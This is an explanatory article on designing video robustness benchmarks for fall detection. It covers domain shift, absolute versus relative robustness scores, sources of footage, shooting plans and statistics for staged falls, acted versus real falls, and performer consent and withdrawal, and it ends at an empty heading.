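# Filmed, edited or generated video for robustness benchmarks: domain shift, performers' privacy and control over what changes

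## What a video robustness benchmark measures and where its footage comes from

A video robustness benchmark is a set of clips with known correct answers, which researchers use to test whether a model that interprets video keeps working when the lighting, room, people, camera or weather changes. An ordinary benchmark gives one figure, the share of clips the model gets right, while a robustness benchmark gives at least two, one for favourable conditions and one for altered ones. Researchers mainly want to measure the gap between them.

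In fall detection, for example, a camera films an older person's room, and a model has to report when that person has fallen. *OmniFall* (Schneider, Marinov and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that falls kill about 684,000 people a year and send more than 37 million to medical care. People who lie on the floor for a long time, unable to call for help, are also more likely to die within a year.

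### The fall detector

Ryu and Jung (2026), in *From zero-target transfer to target-site personalization*, describe how such a system turns video into alerts. The detector gives each short stretch of video, or window, a fall score. A monitoring system compares the score with a threshold and merges overlapping windows so that one fall leads to one alert, which a carer then checks. If the system misses a fall, someone is left on the floor. False alarms waste the carer's time, and Junca and Junca (2026), in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, expect a household to switch off a device that interrupts it twice a day.

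Even "has fallen" needs a definition. Ryu and Jung count a window as positive only if it shows the passage into a fall, so a person who is already on the floor counts as a negative. Schneider and colleagues label the aftermath "fallen" and separate it from "lying", because medical professionals told them the difference matters. In one dataset, two general-purpose video-language models labelled 95 to 97% of the "fallen" clips as "lying". A benchmark builder has to settle the definition before varying anything, because the method depends on knowing which answer should stay the same.

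### Domain shift, and changing one thing at a time

A detector that does well in a laboratory may do badly in a bedroom. The cause is usually called domain shift, a difference between two bodies of footage that can change how a model performs. Ryu and Jung list viewpoint, lighting, layout, compression, occupants and the frequency of falls among the differences between sites.

Domain shift can sharply reduce a model's performance. Schneider and colleagues trained a model on Le2i, a small dataset of acted falls, and it reached a perfect F1 of 100 on test clips from the same dataset. (F1 is a score that drops with both missed falls and false detections.) On videos of genuine accidents, the same model scored 58.8. A model they trained on another acted dataset, UP-Fall, dropped from 72.9 to 16.9. Nobody can identify the cause from these scores alone, because the rooms, cameras, bodies and falls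 all changed together.

This is why changing one thing at a time is appealing. A factor is one property of a clip that the makers vary on purpose, such as the lighting or the age of the person who falls. A perturbation is a change in one factor that should leave the correct answer the same. For example, dimming the lamp doesn't change whether the person fell. Severity is the strength of the perturbation on a fixed scale.

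Lighting can be measured on a physical scale, so anyone with a light meter can repeat a lighting test. *A new design of a fall detection system integrating landmark identification* (2026) reports tests of a camera-based detector at 50 to 1,000 lux, the unit for light that reaches a surface. F1 stayed above 0.93 out of 1 over that range. Below 50 lux, the software's accuracy in locating points on the body fell from about 95% to 85%, and missed detections rose by 8 to 12%.

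Numbered severity levels are more common. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) used five levels for each of fifteen kinds of damage to still photographs, and *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* (Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues, 2023) used five for video. These levels have no unit, so level 3 fog may hide far more of a scene than level 3 brightness.

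Testing a perturbation at a single strength is rarely enough, because models that perform similarly under a mild perturbation can differ widely under a strong one. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models that control a simulated robot at three strengths of each perturbation. Under mild motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5% of its normal success rate and TBD-VLA kept about 68%. Under strong blur, OpenVLA-OFT kept only 2.2%, while TBD-VLA still kept about 68%.

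The condition that a perturbation must leave the correct answer unchanged is easy to break. Schiappa and colleagues include backwards playback among their perturbations. This does no harm for many actions, but a fall in reverse shows a person rising from the floor. They saw the problem in a dataset of everyday actions with objects, where a reversed action often becomes a different action. Camera position can cause similar trouble. Junca and Junca placed the camera low behind a bed for part of their home recording, and all 17 falls that they staged on two of those days ended out of its view. A detector that reports no fall in those clips is hardly wrong about what the footage shows, even though the person fell, and Junca and Junca sensibly kept the clips apart from the falls that the camera could see.

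The changes considered here are common ones that are not designed to defeat a model. Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed measuring average performance over such changes, and most of the work on video robustness that follows them does the same. An adversarial attack instead tests a model's worst-case performance, using a small distortion computed to defeat that particular model.

The cleanest comparison uses a matched pair, two clips meant to differ in only one factor. Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026), in *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, made seven versions of each clip with the same motion, room, camera and clothes, changing only the computer-made figure's skin colour. In one case a model labelled the lighter-skinned figure as cartwheeling and the darker-skinned one as performing capoeira, a Brazilian martial art. Because everything else was fixed, skin colour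 is the only candidate explanation for the different labels. For the fall detector, a matched pair would be one fall in daylight and the identical fall by lamplight, but making the two falls identical is expensive.

### Two scores that can disagree

Let A be a model's accuracy on the clean clips and P its accuracy on the perturbed ones, both in percent. Schiappa and colleagues define two scores, which they compute for each perturbation at each severity and then average:

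absolute robustness = 1 − (A − P)/100

relative robustness = 1 − (A − P)/A

Absolute robustness is 1 − (A − P), where A is the model's accuracy on clean video and P is its accuracy on perturbed video, both written as fractions. Relative robustness divides the loss by A before subtracting it from 1, which simplifies to P/A. This second score is used because a model with high clean accuracy has further to drop.

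Absolute and relative robustness can rank two models in opposite orders, even when both are calculated from the same answers on the same footage. If dimming the lights cuts one fall detector's accuracy from 80% to 60% and another's from 50% to 35%, the second has the higher absolute robustness, 0.85 to 0.80, because it lost 15 points rather than 20. The first has the higher relative robustness, 0.75 to 0.70, because it kept a larger share of its original accuracy.

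This happens in the results of Chen and colleagues and in those of *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 openly available models on questions about damaged videos. The table lists the more accurate model first in each pair.

| Model | A | P | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall detector 1 | 80 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Fall detector 2 | 50 | 35 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
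| Qwen3.5-2B (GRAPE-Bench) | 75.1 | 63.8 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (GRAPE-Bench) | 66.4 | 56.0 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (LIBERO-MOR) | 92.5 | 48.6 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| UniVLA (LIBERO-MOR) | 79.0 | 39.7 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

A benchmark's makers must state which score they use, though it is less clear which one they should use. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors, uses relative robustness on the grounds that it is independent of absolute performance and so allows comparison across models and datasets. This independence is only arithmetic. In the same study, relative robustness tended to rise roughly linearly with accuracy. *CHAOS* (2025), a benchmark for models that read charts, combines a relative and an absolute term in one number, so readers don't have to choose between them, but the result is harder to interpret.

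For a care home, the absolute loss is probably the more useful figure because it gives the number of extra mistakes per hundred clips, but it should never be reported alone. If half the clips in a test contain a fall, a detector that never reports one is 50% accurate in both daylight and darkness, so it earns a perfect 1.00 on both robustness scores. Chen and colleagues advise reading the level of performance together with the change, and He and colleagues, who made GRAPE-Bench, also report both. That seems right, because readers can calculate either score from A and P but can't recover A and P from a single score.

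A measure's name can also mislead. Hendrycks and Dietterich have a measure with "relative" in its name, but it divides a model's increase in errors by the increase for AlexNet, an older image classifier. Because that divisor is the same for every model, the measure ranks models on any one type of corruption exactly as absolute robustness does. In *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?*, He, Boo and Yoon (2026) added lighting, weather, occlusion and camera effects to real clips and reported accuracy drops of up to 35% for open models. The unit of such a figure is worth checking, because a model that starts at 80% accuracy falls to 45% if it loses 35 percentage points, but to 52% if it loses 35 percent of its starting accuracy.

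Accuracy also combines missed falls and false alarms, which a carer would want to keep separate. Junca and Junca trained two conventional detectors on laboratory recordings. Both caught nearly every fall by laboratory subjects who were not in the training data, but in an occupied home they raised 14.2 and 23.9 false alarms a day. The study's main subject, a general-purpose model, raised none in 76 hours of ordinary life but caught only four of the nine acted falls in the camera's view. For falls, it therefore makes sense to compute robustness on the share of falls caught and to report false alarms as a daily count, because neither formula fits a number without a ceiling of 100.

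### Five sources of footage

All of this presupposes clips, and clips can come from five places.

- Staged footage is real video of people who perform actions on request for the dataset. The makers can order a fall of a given type in a given light, but the performers are mostly healthy adults who get straight up again, and nobody falls the same way twice.
- Found footage is real video of events that nobody performed for the dataset, such as the 818 accident videos in OmniFall. The falls are genuine, but the makers control no factor at all, and they cannot ask a man who slipped on an icy step to do it again in better light.
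- Edited footage is real video that someone altered afterwards, with image filters or with a generative model. A filter leaves every movement in place, which gives a matched pair almost for free, but the effect may be a poor copy of the real condition. Junca and Junca imitated cheaper sensors by averaging blocks of pixels, and they warn that real cheap sensors have worse noise and optics.
- Rendered footage is video that a graphics engine computes from a three-dimensional scene. The engine can repeat a motion exactly, but a model that learned from real video may fail on it for reasons unrelated to the factor: Băltărețu and colleagues had to drop two of their five models, which were close to guessing even on the baseline clips.
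- Generated footage is video that a generative model produces from text, an image or other conditions. It offers cheap variety without anyone having to fall, and Schneider and colleagues made 12,000 clips this way, each with a new person and scene. The generator also has habits of its own. Theirs tended to show people smiling as they fell, until the prompts specified a startled or panicked expression.

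### Three meanings of "synthetic"

Authors apply the word "synthetic" to three of these five sources, often without comment. *The Effects of using created Synthetic images in Computer Vision training* (Smutny and Jones, 2025) defines a synthetic image as one that comes from rendering software, and expressly excludes altered photographs and the output of generative networks. Băltărețu and colleagues also mean rendered video, although they call it "generated". In OmniFall, the synthetic part is the output of a video generator. The synthetic set in GRAPE-Bench consists of real videos with rain, fog, blur and similar effects added.

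This confusion matters when someone asks whether synthetic training data can replace real data. Smutny and Jones trained a small image classifier to tell cats from dogs. It classified 64.1% of real photographs correctly when trained only on rendered pictures, against 91.9% when trained on real ones. Schneider and colleagues found the opposite for falls. Their model reached an F1 of 64.2 on genuine accidents when trained only on generated clips, against 61.2 for the same kind of model trained on staged footage. These results can both be true because they concern different materials and tasks, so readers should check which kind of synthetic data a general claim refers to.

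The source of the clips also affects whether only the intended factor changes, whether scores hold on real footage, and what the makers owe the people in the clips. If a performer repeats a fall by lamplight, the speed of the fall may change along with the light. One model can beat another on one kind of footage and lose to it on another, a ranking reversal that He and colleagues found between added and natural bad weather. Because of such reversals, benchmark makers can keep an anchor set, a small set of real clips for checking or correcting scores from edited, rendered or generated ones. Some of the people in the clips agreed to be filmed falling, but others may never have heard of the dataset.

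## Filming actors so that one thing changes at a time

Staged footage lets a benchmark's makers repeat a fall with one thing changed, but only if they plan the whole shoot around that repetition. They have to make most of the decisions before anyone books a room.

### The shooting plan

The makers first write a scenario for each action, covering what the performer does, which objects they use and what the correct answer will be. In one scenario for the fall detector, the performer might walk in from the left, trip on the rug, drop forwards onto hands and knees and stay down for ten seconds. The makers then list the factors and choose the versions of each, such as four lighting set-ups and three outfits.

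Everything that isn't on the list of factors to vary has to stay fixed. Tape on the floor marks where the performer starts and lands, and a recorded countdown sets when the fall begins. The crew should also lock the camera's exposure, because automatic exposure brightens a dim room and undoes part of the lighting change. Some factors affect others however careful the crew is. A padded coat changes how the performer looks, but it also softens the landing, and the performer may fall harder in it.

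Filming costs depend heavily on which combinations the makers choose to film. Suppose they want ten actions, eight performers, four lighting set-ups and three outfits, with two takes (filmed performances) of each combination. Filming every combination, called a full factorial design, needs 10 × 8 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 1,920 takes. At four minutes each, they take 128 hours, or 16 hours for each performer. If four of the ten actions are falls, each performer has to fall 96 times.

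A shorter plan starts from a baseline, such as daylight and everyday clothes, and changes one factor at a time. This reduces the twelve combinations of lighting and outfit to six: the baseline, three other lighting set-ups and two other outfits. It halves the shoot to 960 takes and 64 hours.

The cheaper plan cannot show whether lighting and outfit interact, that is, whether the effect of one depends on the other. If a dark tracksuit lowered a detector's accuracy by two points in daylight, and lamplight lowered it by five points when the performer wore everyday clothes, we would expect a dark tracksuit by lamplight to lower it by about seven. But the performer may be almost invisible against a dark carpet, and the real loss could be thirty points, which none of the 960 takes would reveal.

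The smaller plan also saves less than it appears to, because every clip in the full plan serves both comparisons. The full plan has 480 clips for each lighting set-up and 640 for each outfit, while the smaller plan has only 160 for each condition. For most projects, the sensible compromise is probably to change one factor at a time and then add the few combinations that there is reason to worry about. Adding the dark tracksuit by lamplight, for example, would require 160 more takes.

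The order of filming can spoil either plan. Relighting a room takes longer than changing a shirt, so a crew will be tempted to film all the daylight takes first and all the lamplight takes last. By then the performers are tired and have learned how to land, so fatigue and practice change along with the light. With eight performers and four set-ups, the crew can rotate the order so that each set-up comes first for two performers, second for two others, and so on.

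Viewpoint is the only factor that can be varied without extra acting. Four synchronised cameras turn 1,920 takes into 7,680 clips, and the clips of one take are the best matched pairs possible in staged footage because they show the same fall. The cameras need a common clock because, at 30 frames a second, a camera that runs half a second late is 15 frames out, which can push the fall into a different window of the detector's input.

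### Why every take needs a second one

Two takes are never identical, even with the same marks, countdown and lamp. The performer leans a little further or puts out a hand sooner. If the detector catches the fall filmed in daylight but misses the one filmed in lamplight, the lighting may not be the cause. Repeating takes under unchanged conditions shows how much difference to expect from repetition alone.

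The best-documented use of this idea comes from tabletop physics. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that tests whether video generators can correctly continue a filmed scene, such as a row of dominoes starting to topple. They filmed 66 scenarios twice under the same conditions, each time from three angles, which gave 396 eight-second clips. They attributed the remaining differences between the two takes to chaotic motion, slight changes in friction and variations in force.

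To measure those differences, they marked the parts of the picture where something moved, then divided the area that moved in both takes by the area that moved in either. Identical takes would score 1. The real pairs averaged 0.678 for where movement happened, 0.577 for where and how much, and 0.535 for where and when. These scores are low for a static camera and a carefully repeated experiment, so two takes of a person acting out a fall are unlikely to match much better.

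Motamed and colleagues then used the difference between real takes as their reference level. A generated video gets 100% if it resembles the first take as closely as the second take does. The best model scored 29.5% in early 2025, and by June 2026 the highest published score was 62.6%.

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the benchmark, found two faults that anyone who repeats takes could reproduce. The original score divides a model's average by the average agreement between takes over all scenarios. Suppose the two takes overlap by 0.3 in one scenario and by 0.9 in another, an average of 0.6. A video as good as a second take would then score 0.5 in the first scenario and 1.5 in the second. The corrected score divides each clip's result by that clip's own take-to-take agreement and caps it at 1. The correction did not change the ranking of the six models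 tested, but it lets a reader trace a poor score to particular clips.

The other fault, which did more damage, was movement that had nothing to do with the experiment, such as that of the grabber tool that released a falling object. Rädsch and colleagues found it in 59 of the 198 first-take clips, and the score counted it as part of the action. Removing it lowered every model's score, Wan 2.2's the most. Together with clearer text prompts, the corrections moved Wan 2.2 from first place to third. The old and new rankings had a Kendall correlation of only 0.46, where 1 means the same order. In footage of staged falls, the equivalent would be a crew member's arm pulling the rug.

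A robustness benchmark can use repeated takes more simply, by running the model on both takes and counting how often its answers differ. If a detector changes its answer on 6% of pairs with the same lighting and on 15% of pairs with different lighting, the change in lighting can account for only the extra nine percentage points. Without a repeat take under the same lighting, a reader would attribute the full 15% to the lighting.

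### How much information the clips carry

A total of 1,920 clips sounds like plenty, but only eight people appear in them. Clips of one performer share a build, a gait and a way of going down, so a model that misses one of her falls is more likely to miss the next. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of clips per performer, and r is the correlation between the model's results on two clips of the same performer. Dividing the total number of clips by the design effect gives the number of independent clips that would carry the same information.

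With 240 clips per actor and a correlation of just 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 239 × 0.05, or about 13. The 1,920 clips therefore give about as much information as 148 independent clips. For a model with 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error grows from ±1.8 points to ±6.4, which is larger than many of the differences between models that benchmarks report. The table keeps the correlation at 0.05 and varies the cast.

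| Performers | Clips each | Total clips | Design effect | Worth in independent clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 240 | 1,920 | 12.95 | 148 |
| 8 | 120 | 960 | 6.95 | 138 |
| 16 | 120 | 1,920 | 6.95 | 276 |
| 48 | 40 | 1,920 | 2.95 | 651 |

Halving the filming with the same eight people loses almost no information, while doubling the cast nearly doubles it. Eight performers can't provide more information than 8/0.05 = 160 independent clips, however many falls they film. The 0.05 is an assumed correlation between clips of the same performer, and makers should estimate their own figure from a pilot.

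This correction applies in full to a model's overall accuracy and to comparisons between groups of performers, such as old and young. A comparison of daylight with lamplight needs a smaller correction, because every performer appears in both and whatever makes a performer hard to detect largely cancels out. The size of the remaining correction depends on how much the effect of lamplight varies between performers.

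Extra cameras don't make up for having few performers. One of the staged datasets that Schneider and colleagues include in OmniFall used eight synchronised cameras, which turned 18 minutes of action into almost two and a half hours of video. Because it has only one performer, it can't be used to estimate how much the results depend on who falls.

### Two large filmed datasets

MEVA is a big-budget dataset of security-camera video. To make it, Corona, Osterdahl and colleagues hired about 100 actors for about three weeks at a training site in Indiana that has real streets and buildings (*MEVA*, 2020). They recorded 9,303 hours with 38 ground-level cameras, some thermal, and added drone footage and GPS tracks of the actors. The scripts covered 37 activities, from sitting down to stealing an object. All but one of the video cameras had a fixed orientation, and all kept time by GPS, according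 to *An overview on the evaluated video retrieval tasks at TRECVID 2022* (2023).

Labelling was a tighter limit than filming. Annotators labelled 144 hours, about 1.5% of the ground-camera video. Although scripts were meant to guarantee a minimum number of examples of each activity, the number in the public part ranges from 5 to 750 per activity.

Changing one factor at a time requires tight control, but when Corona and colleagues scripted each actor in detail, with exact times and places, the actors concentrated on hitting their cues and stopped behaving naturally. They got more realistic behavior by giving a direction card to the leader of a squad of five to eight people, who then handed out the roles. For the fall detector, this suggests marking the start and the landing spot, leaving the performer some freedom in between, and using repeated takes to measure the resulting variation.

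MEVA's crew filmed four to eight short-scenario takes a day and deliberately changed the actors, vehicles, props or crowding between them. They filmed in snow in March and extreme heat in May, but the actors also changed from jackets to T-shirts and huddled together in the cold. The footage gives a detector a varied test but contains no matched pairs, so if a model fails on the March footage, nobody can tell whether snow, coats or huddling caused the failure. The resets took 5 to 10 minutes, though with a huge cast. At that pace, 1,920 takes would need 160 to 320 hours for resets alone, so the four minutes in the worked example suits only short actions in one room.

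In *Perception Test*, Pătrăucean, Smaira and colleagues (2023) instead had people film at home. They wrote 37 scripts with two to five variations each, and about 100 participants from different countries filmed them with household objects, mostly on mobile phones. At least a dozen people filmed each variation, producing 11,609 clips averaging 23 seconds. If the participants contributed equally and the correlation were again 0.05, those clips would provide about as much information as 1,720 independent ones. That is nearly twelve times the figure for the eight-performer shoot, from six times as many clips.

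Unlike perturbations, many of the variations change the correct answer. In one script a participant makes tea properly, and in a variation the kettle is empty. The question and answer options stay the same, so a model can't succeed by guessing from the wording. A fall benchmark needs such clips too. If a performer lowers herself carefully to the floor, in the same room and clothes as in the fall, the clip exposes a detector that reports a fall whenever somebody is on the ground.

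For scripts that called for two viewpoints, most participants filmed the action once, moved the camera and repeated it. Only a few filmed with two devices at once. The repeated videos therefore differ in the take as well as the viewpoint, which a second device would have prevented.

Pătrăucean and colleagues also asked 30 people 126 of the questions. They answered 91.4% correctly, compared with 46.2% for the best model at the time without further training. Some of the human mistakes came from situations that were hard to judge from the camera angle. A small human test like this is worth copying because it catches clips in which the answer isn't visible.

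### What acting itself changes

Everything so far depends on an acted fall being a fair substitute for a real one. Researchers use actors because real falls are rare. Bagalà, Becker and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls*, estimate that capturing 100 real falls would take about 100,000 days of recording, or roughly 300 years of recording one person.

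The most detailed comparisons of acted and real falls use accelerometers, worn sensors that record changes in movement, rather than cameras. *Comparison of acceleration signals of simulated and real-world backward falls* (Klenk, Becker and colleagues, 2011) compared five real backward falls by four older people with falls by 18 healthy students. The researchers first told the students to fall backwards like a frail old person. The real falls had more varied acceleration and a higher peak jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) than these acted falls. In another experiment, the researchers released the students from a backward lean and told them to avoid falling if they could. The students' falls in this experiment had higher values than the real falls on every measure.

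The students' falls were too tame under one instruction and too violent under the other. Since the wording of a director's request affects how actors fall, the makers should record it and keep it fixed. Wording between the two might produce more realistic falls, but five falls are little evidence for choosing it.

To test how such differences affect detectors, Bagalà and colleagues ran 13 published algorithms on 29 real falls. Most of the algorithms' inventors had tested them on acted falls. On average, the algorithms caught 57.0% of the real falls and correctly dismissed 83.0% of the other active minutes. In day-long recordings, one from each of three people, the number of false alarms ranged from 3 to 85. The clearest case is an algorithm that had a perfect score on acted falls but caught 83% of the real ones. Its false alarms rose from 0.6 a day in the original test to about five.

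Volunteers know they are about to fall and land on something soft, and Bagalà and colleagues found that thresholds set on their falls didn't suit real falls. Several algorithms registered a fall only if the person ended up lying flat, but some of the patients had dropped to their knees or fallen against a table. Other algorithms missed gentle falls onto a bed or sofa.

These two studies don't independently confirm each other, because they share several researchers and draw on recordings from the same European project. Another weakness is that most of the falls in the later study came from patients with progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare disease that affects balance. Still, the wider literature points the same way. *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* (Broadley, Klenk and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 22 articles and concluded that detectors from the laboratory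 perform poorly on real-world data.

Better acting may close part of the gap. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* describes a detector trained on laboratory falls that were modelled on the most common circumstances of real falls among older adults. It detected eight of ten real falls, with roughly one to four false alarms a day. This is encouraging, but with only ten falls, the true detection rate could be anywhere between about 45% and 97%, and the improvement may come as much from the machine-learning method as from the acting.

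None of these figures carries over directly to cameras. A worn sensor registers the force of an impact, which a mattress changes drastically, while a camera records posture, speed and surroundings. *Camera-based fall detection using real-world versus simulated data* (Debard, 2015) tested a detector on several months of video from the homes of seven older people. The detector had matched three earlier ones on a public set of acted falls, but it did far worse on the real recordings, mainly because of false alarms. False alarms happen when nobody is falling, so much of that failure probably reflects the messiness of daily life rather than bad acting. The same caution applies to the drop that Schneider and colleagues found between staged and genuine falls.

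Newer models may recognise that a scene is acted, which wasn't a problem with older detectors. *From Sports to Safety* (2026), a benchmark on anticipating accidents, began with hazards that its makers acted out and filmed. In several cases the model they tested called a plausible hazard safe, sometimes adding that the scene looked rehearsed or staged. The model was in a sense right, because nobody was in danger, but the clip was labelled as a hazard, so the score would have measured how well the model spots acting. The makers replaced their footage with real videos from YouTube.

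Faces can also show that someone is acting. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) uses an established rule that a genuine smile raises the cheeks, while a posed one moves only the mouth. The audit found no comparably consistent test for other expressions, and it counted recognisable film actors as posed. It is therefore better evidence that faces can carry signs of acting than that models rely on them. For falls, a benchmark maker can have a model label each clip as staged or not, then check whether the model's errors are concentrated in the clips it labels as staged.

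A more direct remedy is to copy real falls one at a time. *Re-Enactment as a Method to Reproduce Real-World Fall Events* describes performers who worked from the sensor recording of a single real fall, in which someone stumbled over a doorsill, dropped to the knees and stood up again. After each attempt, the researchers compared the new signal with the original. The first attempt, from rough instructions, matched the original least well, and landing on a soft mattress made the impact unrealistic. With video, a performer could copy an accident from found footage movement by movement, in a similar room and under a similar camera. Comparing a model's answers on the two clips would come much closer to isolating the effect of acting than any of the comparisons above.

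## Getting consent from performers and keeping it valid

In the full shooting plan for the fall detector, each performer falls 96 times. The makers then share the clips with people the performer will never meet, because a benchmark is of little use if only its makers can run it. Performers can meaningfully agree to this only if someone explains it before filming. The agreement also has to remain valid years later, when a researcher wants to use the clips differently or a performer wants them back.

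### What to settle before filming

The consent form should start with a purpose narrow enough to rule out some uses. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued Lovo over recordings they had sold for limited uses. Judge Oetken's ruling in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) sets out their allegations. An anonymous Lovo employee promised Lehrman that the recordings were for internal, academic research only, and paid him $1,200. Sage received $400 for what the buyer called test scripts. Lovo then sold artificial copies of both voices to its subscribers, which the actors discovered when they heard Lehrman's voice narrating a podcast. These allegations had not gone to trial, but the court let the contract claims proceed, and the actors' chat messages asking for limits on use helped their case.

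The form should also say who will receive the recordings, which could be anyone if they are released publicly. In 2023, Meta and Realeyes, a company that measures emotion from video, hired out-of-work actors to perform emotions on camera. No Film School, drawing on an MIT Technology Review report, quotes an agreement that let outside researchers use the recordings "beyond the control of Meta". Performers may also forget that strangers have to label the clips. Workers at the contractor Sama, who labelled video from Meta's smart glasses, could see faces, bodies and personal documents. According to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*, they had no way to flag footage they thought was recorded without consent.

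Consent forms need separate questions about commercial use and model training. The Realeyes job posting promised not to use any actor's "individual likeness" commercially. The Intercept (2023) reported that the posting also offered $300 for two hours of work to "train an AI database to better express human emotions". Both can be true, because a company can build a product from many people's expressions without showing any one of them. Benchmark makers also have their own reason to forbid training, since a model trained on the test clips may have memorized them, making its score a poor measure of robustness.

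The hardest part of consent for a robustness benchmark is whether anyone may later alter the performer's face, body or voice. Suppose a performer agrees to trip over a rug. A year later the makers want to know whether visible injuries confuse the detector, so they add blood to her face. Another team edits a knife into her hand and uses the clip to test security cameras. Anyone who sees a single frame without its caption will see a real, recognisable woman who seems to be badly hurt or committing a crime. Her agreement to a staged fall can't reasonably cover either edit.

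Some actors who licensed their likeness to AI companies have been surprised by how it was used. The Star's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms* (2025) reports that the South Korean actor Simon Lee found his digital double posing as a surgeon and a gynaecologist to promote dubious cures. The British actor Dan Dewhirst licensed his face to the avatar company Synthesia and later found it in Venezuelan propaganda, according to International Business Times' *Actor Sells Likeness To AI Firm*. Synthesia told reporters that its moderators had missed a few propaganda videos, according to PetaPixel's *Actors are Regretting Licensing Their Likeness to AI Companies* (2025). Both men had at least agreed to become avatars, which a benchmark performer has not. A good consent form would show an example of each kind of edit and let performers accept fog or dim light while refusing injuries, crimes or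 invented speech.

Payment should cover the licence as well as the hours worked. OECD's *Actor's Image Used Without Consent in AI-Generated TikTok Ads* (2025) describes a man who sold the use of his face for $750 and then found it being used to present horoscopes on TikTok. His contract set no clear limits, and he received no royalties.

The form has to state how to withdraw and when the permission ends. Lee's contract prevented him from getting his videos taken down. Meta's agreement allowed derivative works "irrevocably and in perpetuity". Mundy (2026), in a law review note, expects that without legal limits an actor will soon sign away their likeness permanently. Benchmark makers don't need such terms. They can give an end date and a contact address, and state which uses they will not be able to undo.

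### FHIBE, the most developed procedure so far

In November 2025, Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a set of photographs for finding bias in computer vision. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes its 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. FHIBE's consent procedure goes further than that of any other evaluation dataset of people, and most of that procedure would also work for video.

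Outside data vendors recruited adults who submitted photographs of themselves, including old ones. An independent ethics board approved the project. The consent forms were in English, so recruits had to pass a short English test. Sony also barred vendors from rewarding people who recruited others and from giving participants anything beyond technical help with signing up, because either could rush people through the consent form.

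According to Hutiri and Hoag's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, the invitation had to give the pay range, explain that the images would be public, and warn that strangers might use them for deepfakes, catfishing (luring people with a false identity) or political purposes. Participants then signed a form covering the sharing of face and body images and the transfer of their data to countries with weaker protection. Vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time, and the median payment to the people pictured was 12 times the applicable minimum. Hutiri and Hoag's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* adds that vendors had to report how they had worked out both the rate and the hours.

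Users may not train models on FHIBE, except to detect or reduce bias. They may not try to identify anyone, or use the images to evaluate tools for law enforcement or for spotting suspicious behaviour. The datasheet also forbids derivative works of the images, so a team would need new permission to publish darkened or foggy copies as a robustness benchmark. Anyone who copies FHIBE's terms for a video benchmark should change the ban on derivative works.

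Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony promises to handle each request within 30 days, issue a new version without the images and email all registered users asking them to delete the old one. Where possible, it replaces each withdrawn image with the closest match in pronouns, age group and ancestry. Participants accept that withdrawing can't affect publications or technology that others have already derived from their data. No image of a person may stay in the dataset for more than 20 years.

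Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) describes how the team removed bystanders, who had not signed consent forms, from its images. The team used an image generator to paint them out, along with details such as number plates, and then checked every picture by hand. About 10% of the images needed these removals. The team had considered blurring but expected painting out to protect privacy better and preserve more of the scene. On four tasks, models performed about equally well before and after the removals.

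Sony bought 28,703 images for nearly $308,500 and spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. The total was about $74 per published image, or $383 per person, excluding the salaries of the 25 staff who worked on the project. One in five of the purchased images failed because of problems with the consent or copyright forms.

Paying people properly may also have attracted fraud. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 images because they suspected the sender was not the person pictured. They then searched by hand for 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found 14 of them online, or 3.5%. At the same rate, a search for the rest would find more than 50 others. Finding someone online doesn't prove fraud, since people can submit photographs they have already posted. A film crew can avoid most such fraud by checking performers' identities in person.

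Xiang and colleagues also concede that their pictures are less varied than scraped ones. FHIBE scored 69.6 on a diversity measure where higher is better, against 86 to 151 for three datasets collected without consent. People in FHIBE tend to stand near the camera in the middle of the frame, which probably helps explain why models did better on it than on scraped images for many tasks. A consent-based benchmark can therefore make models look more capable than they are.

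FHIBE's most awkward limit for fall detection is that it excluded adults whose illness or cognitive impairment made them vulnerable. It also excluded children because of complications for privacy and rights, as its lead researcher explains in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025). Older people are underrepresented. The exclusions are defensible for a general dataset, but frail people with dementia are among those a fall detector most needs to recognise. Filming them would require a separate procedure, with a legal representative and close attention to any sign that the person wants to stop.

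### What video adds

If a video has sound, even a few words of surprise during a fall may be enough for a listener to recognise the performer. Video also records gait, which can identify people whose faces are hidden. If the performer falls at home, the camera may pick up family photographs, letters and the layout of the rooms. Hiring one furnished set for everyone would avoid that, but it would also remove the variety of real homes.

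Other people in shot are harder to handle because they move. At 30 frames a second, 1,920 ten-second clips contain 576,000 frames, about 56 times the number of photographs in FHIBE. Nobody will check each frame by hand, and a bystander is still visible if the software misses them in a few frames. Closing the set and asking everyone who might enter it, including the crew, to sign takes less work.

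### When a performer withdraws

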